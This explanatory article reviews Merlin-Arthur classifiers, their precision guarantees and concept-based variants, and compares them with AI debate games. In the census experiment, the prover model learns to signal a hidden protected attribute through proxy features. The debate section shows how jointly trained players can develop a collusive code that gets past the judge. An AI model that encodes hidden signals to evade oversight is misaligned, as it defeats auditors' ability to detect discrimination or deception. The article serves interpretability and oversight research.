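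Wäldchen and colleagues use two measures. Completeness is how often Arthur gives the right class from Merlin's selection. Soundness is how often Morgana fails to make Arthur give a wrong class, including when Arthur answers "Don't know". An auditor can measure both on test data.

The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's selections. For example, if Merlin shows a certain patch for a boat, its precision is the share of all pictures with that patch that are boats. Let ε_c be Arthur's error rate with Merlin's selections and ε_s the rate at which Morgana fools Arthur, each for the worse of the two classes. Then

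average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

where B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The number α compares how successfully Morgana and Merlin find the features that convince Arthur. If Morgana is a weak searcher, α is small and good soundness means little.

The number κ measures a problematic kind of correlation in the data, and it is 6 in the following example. Class 1 has six pictures with a different fish in each and one picture with six different fruits. Class 2 has six pictures with one of those fruits each and one picture with all six fish. Each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so none of them is evidence for either class. Yet if Merlin shows a fish for class 1 and a fruit for class 2, the scheme fails on only 2 of the 14 pictures.

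The bound depends heavily on κ. With two equally common classes, α = 1 and both error rates at 5%, it guarantees an average precision of 0.90 if κ is 1, 0.71 if κ is 6 and 0.44 if κ is 20. Guessing would give 0.50, so the last guarantee is worthless. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and 1/α stay moderate, but they can't confirm this for a given dataset. The theorem also assumes two classes and exactly one right class for each input.

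They checked the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, for which they could estimate precision directly. The bound was never above the estimate, but was far below it when Merlin could show only a few pixels.

A second experiment tested whether the system could hide discrimination. Wäldchen and colleagues trained it on census records to accept only men, let Merlin show one feature, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. They first removed marital status and relationship, which are strongly correlated with sex and would have given Merlin another way to communicate it. When they ignored soundness, Merlin learned to show education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could still discriminate. When they required high soundness, a moderate penalty no longer stopped Merlin from showing sex. A larger penalty did, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, about as good as guessing.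 The guarantee covers whether a feature is informative, and an informative feature can still stand in for a protected one.

### Why an ordinary debate doesn't give the same guarantee

In a debate, the judge sees the features from both players together. Wäldchen and colleagues show with a counterexample that a helper and a judge can then succeed with uninformative features. Each input is a pair of numbers. The pair (3, 4) belongs to class 1, but (3, 2) and (5, 4), which each share one number with it, belong to class 2. Neither number in (3, 4) is therefore enough on its own to identify the pair's class.

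Suppose the helper always shows the smaller number, and the judge picks the pair with the largest sum that fits everything both players have shown. For (3, 4), the helper shows that the first number is 3, and the judge correctly picks (3, 4) over (3, 2). If the misleading player also shows the 3, the judge's choice stays the same, and if it shows the 4, it confirms the right answer. When both players show the 3, the judge succeeds only because its rule takes into account how the helper chooses. In the Merlin-Arthur game, Morgana could show Arthur the 4 alone, and Arthur would wrongly pick (5, 4) by the same rule.

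Irving and colleagues trained their judge on random pixels before the game and kept it unchanged afterwards, so it couldn't develop a code with the honest player. They warned that training the judge and the players together would be a particularly bad test of debate. Kori and colleagues train the surrogate and the agents together, so their debates have less protection against such a code.

### From pixels to concepts

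Merlin-Arthur classifiers that work on pixels perform badly on ordinary photographs. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, let Merlin and Morgana select from a list of concepts instead. A separate model called CLIP, which relates images to text, measures how well each concept matches the photograph. Merlin then selects 32 concepts, and Arthur classifies the photograph from those alone. The table gives percentages, with ResNet-50 as an ordinary classifier for comparison:

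| Dataset | ResNet-50 accuracy | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 15.3 | 96.3 | 83.3 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 35.1 | 99.7 | 67.0 | 99.9 |
| COCOLogic | 65.8 | 42.6 | 97.7 | 75.4 | 97.9 |

Soundness was high even where the pixel version was nearly useless, because an Arthur that always answered "Don't know" would score 100% on soundness. Soundness therefore has to be interpreted together with completeness.

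The concept version is practical, but its guarantee is harder to use. Turan and colleagues say that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data, and that precision is hard to estimate with CLIP because exact values rarely recur. They therefore treat the theory as motivation and don't measure the guarantee in their experiments.

The explanation also leaves out how Arthur combines the concepts. It lists 32 concepts that Arthur could use, but not which ones matter only when another is present. Such combinations evidently matter in COCOLogic, where the classes follow logical rules about the objects in a photograph. A linear classifier that used concepts scored 58.8% there, and a nonlinear one scored 70.1%.

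Morgana also does not prevent Arthur from learning a misleading cue. In one set of artificial scenes, such cues predicted the class in the training data but not in the test data. When all the training scenes contained the cues, Arthur's accuracy fell by 5.2 points on the test scenes, compared with 3.7 for a nonlinear classifier without Merlin and Morgana. After Turan and colleagues left the cues out of 1% of the training scenes, Arthur's accuracy fell by 2.3 points and the other classifier's by 4.3. A cue that always predicts the label in training counts as informative in the game, so the method needs some examples without it.

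### When the answer depends on several features together

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a simplified game called feature debate. Two players argue about the value of a function by revealing one true feature at a time, up to N each. The judge knows how likely each combination of features is and updates its estimate correctly after each argument, but infers nothing from what the players leave out. The player whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate does better.

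If each player can reveal N features and the answer depends on at most N, the honest player can reveal all the relevant ones, so the debate reaches the right answer. With even one more relevant feature, the debate can fail completely. Suppose a lender approves a loan only if ten conditions hold, each with a probability of ½, and all ten do hold. If each player can reveal two features, the honest one reveals two of the conditions and the other reveals irrelevant facts. The judge then estimates the chance of approval at 1 in 256, although the correct probability is 1.

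Features can also interact in a way that gives the judge no information until the last one is presented. Suppose the output is 1 if an odd number of three features are on and 0 otherwise, and each feature is on with probability ½. The judge's estimate stays at ½ after the first two features, then moves to 0 or 1 after the third. By Kori and colleagues' definition, the strengths would be 0, 0 and ½, whichever feature came last. A reader could conclude that only the last feature mattered, although all three were equally necessary.

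If features are usually off but are on in this case, each new one can reverse the judge's estimate, so the player who speaks last has a large advantage. A player can also waste the other player's turns by raising a misleading point that takes several arguments to answer. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the order of the players makes a big difference. If it does, the debate is probably far from the truth. In the six-pixel version of the pixel game, when the liar had to commit to a digit, the honest player won 90.4% of the time going second and 87.4% going first. When the liar could change its claim, the figures were 81.5% and 67.4%. In Kori and colleagues' debates, the proponent always goes first and the opponent last, so letting the opponent start would be a useful test.

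If each feature is independent evidence, meaning that its weight doesn't depend on the other features, the judge can add up the evidence in log-odds, and the order of the arguments makes no difference. But one number per feature also describes the answer in this case, because there are no interactions to lose. Feature debate therefore works best where feature attribution already does well, and worst on the joint effects that attributions leave out.

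Kovařík and Carey expect debates to work better when players can make broader claims and have to stand by them, such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear". If a model computes a + 2bc, for example, a player could claim that b matters only when c is present, and the judge could check this by running the model four times. The players in the pixel game and in Kori and colleagues' debates can't make such a claim because they can only put forward single features.
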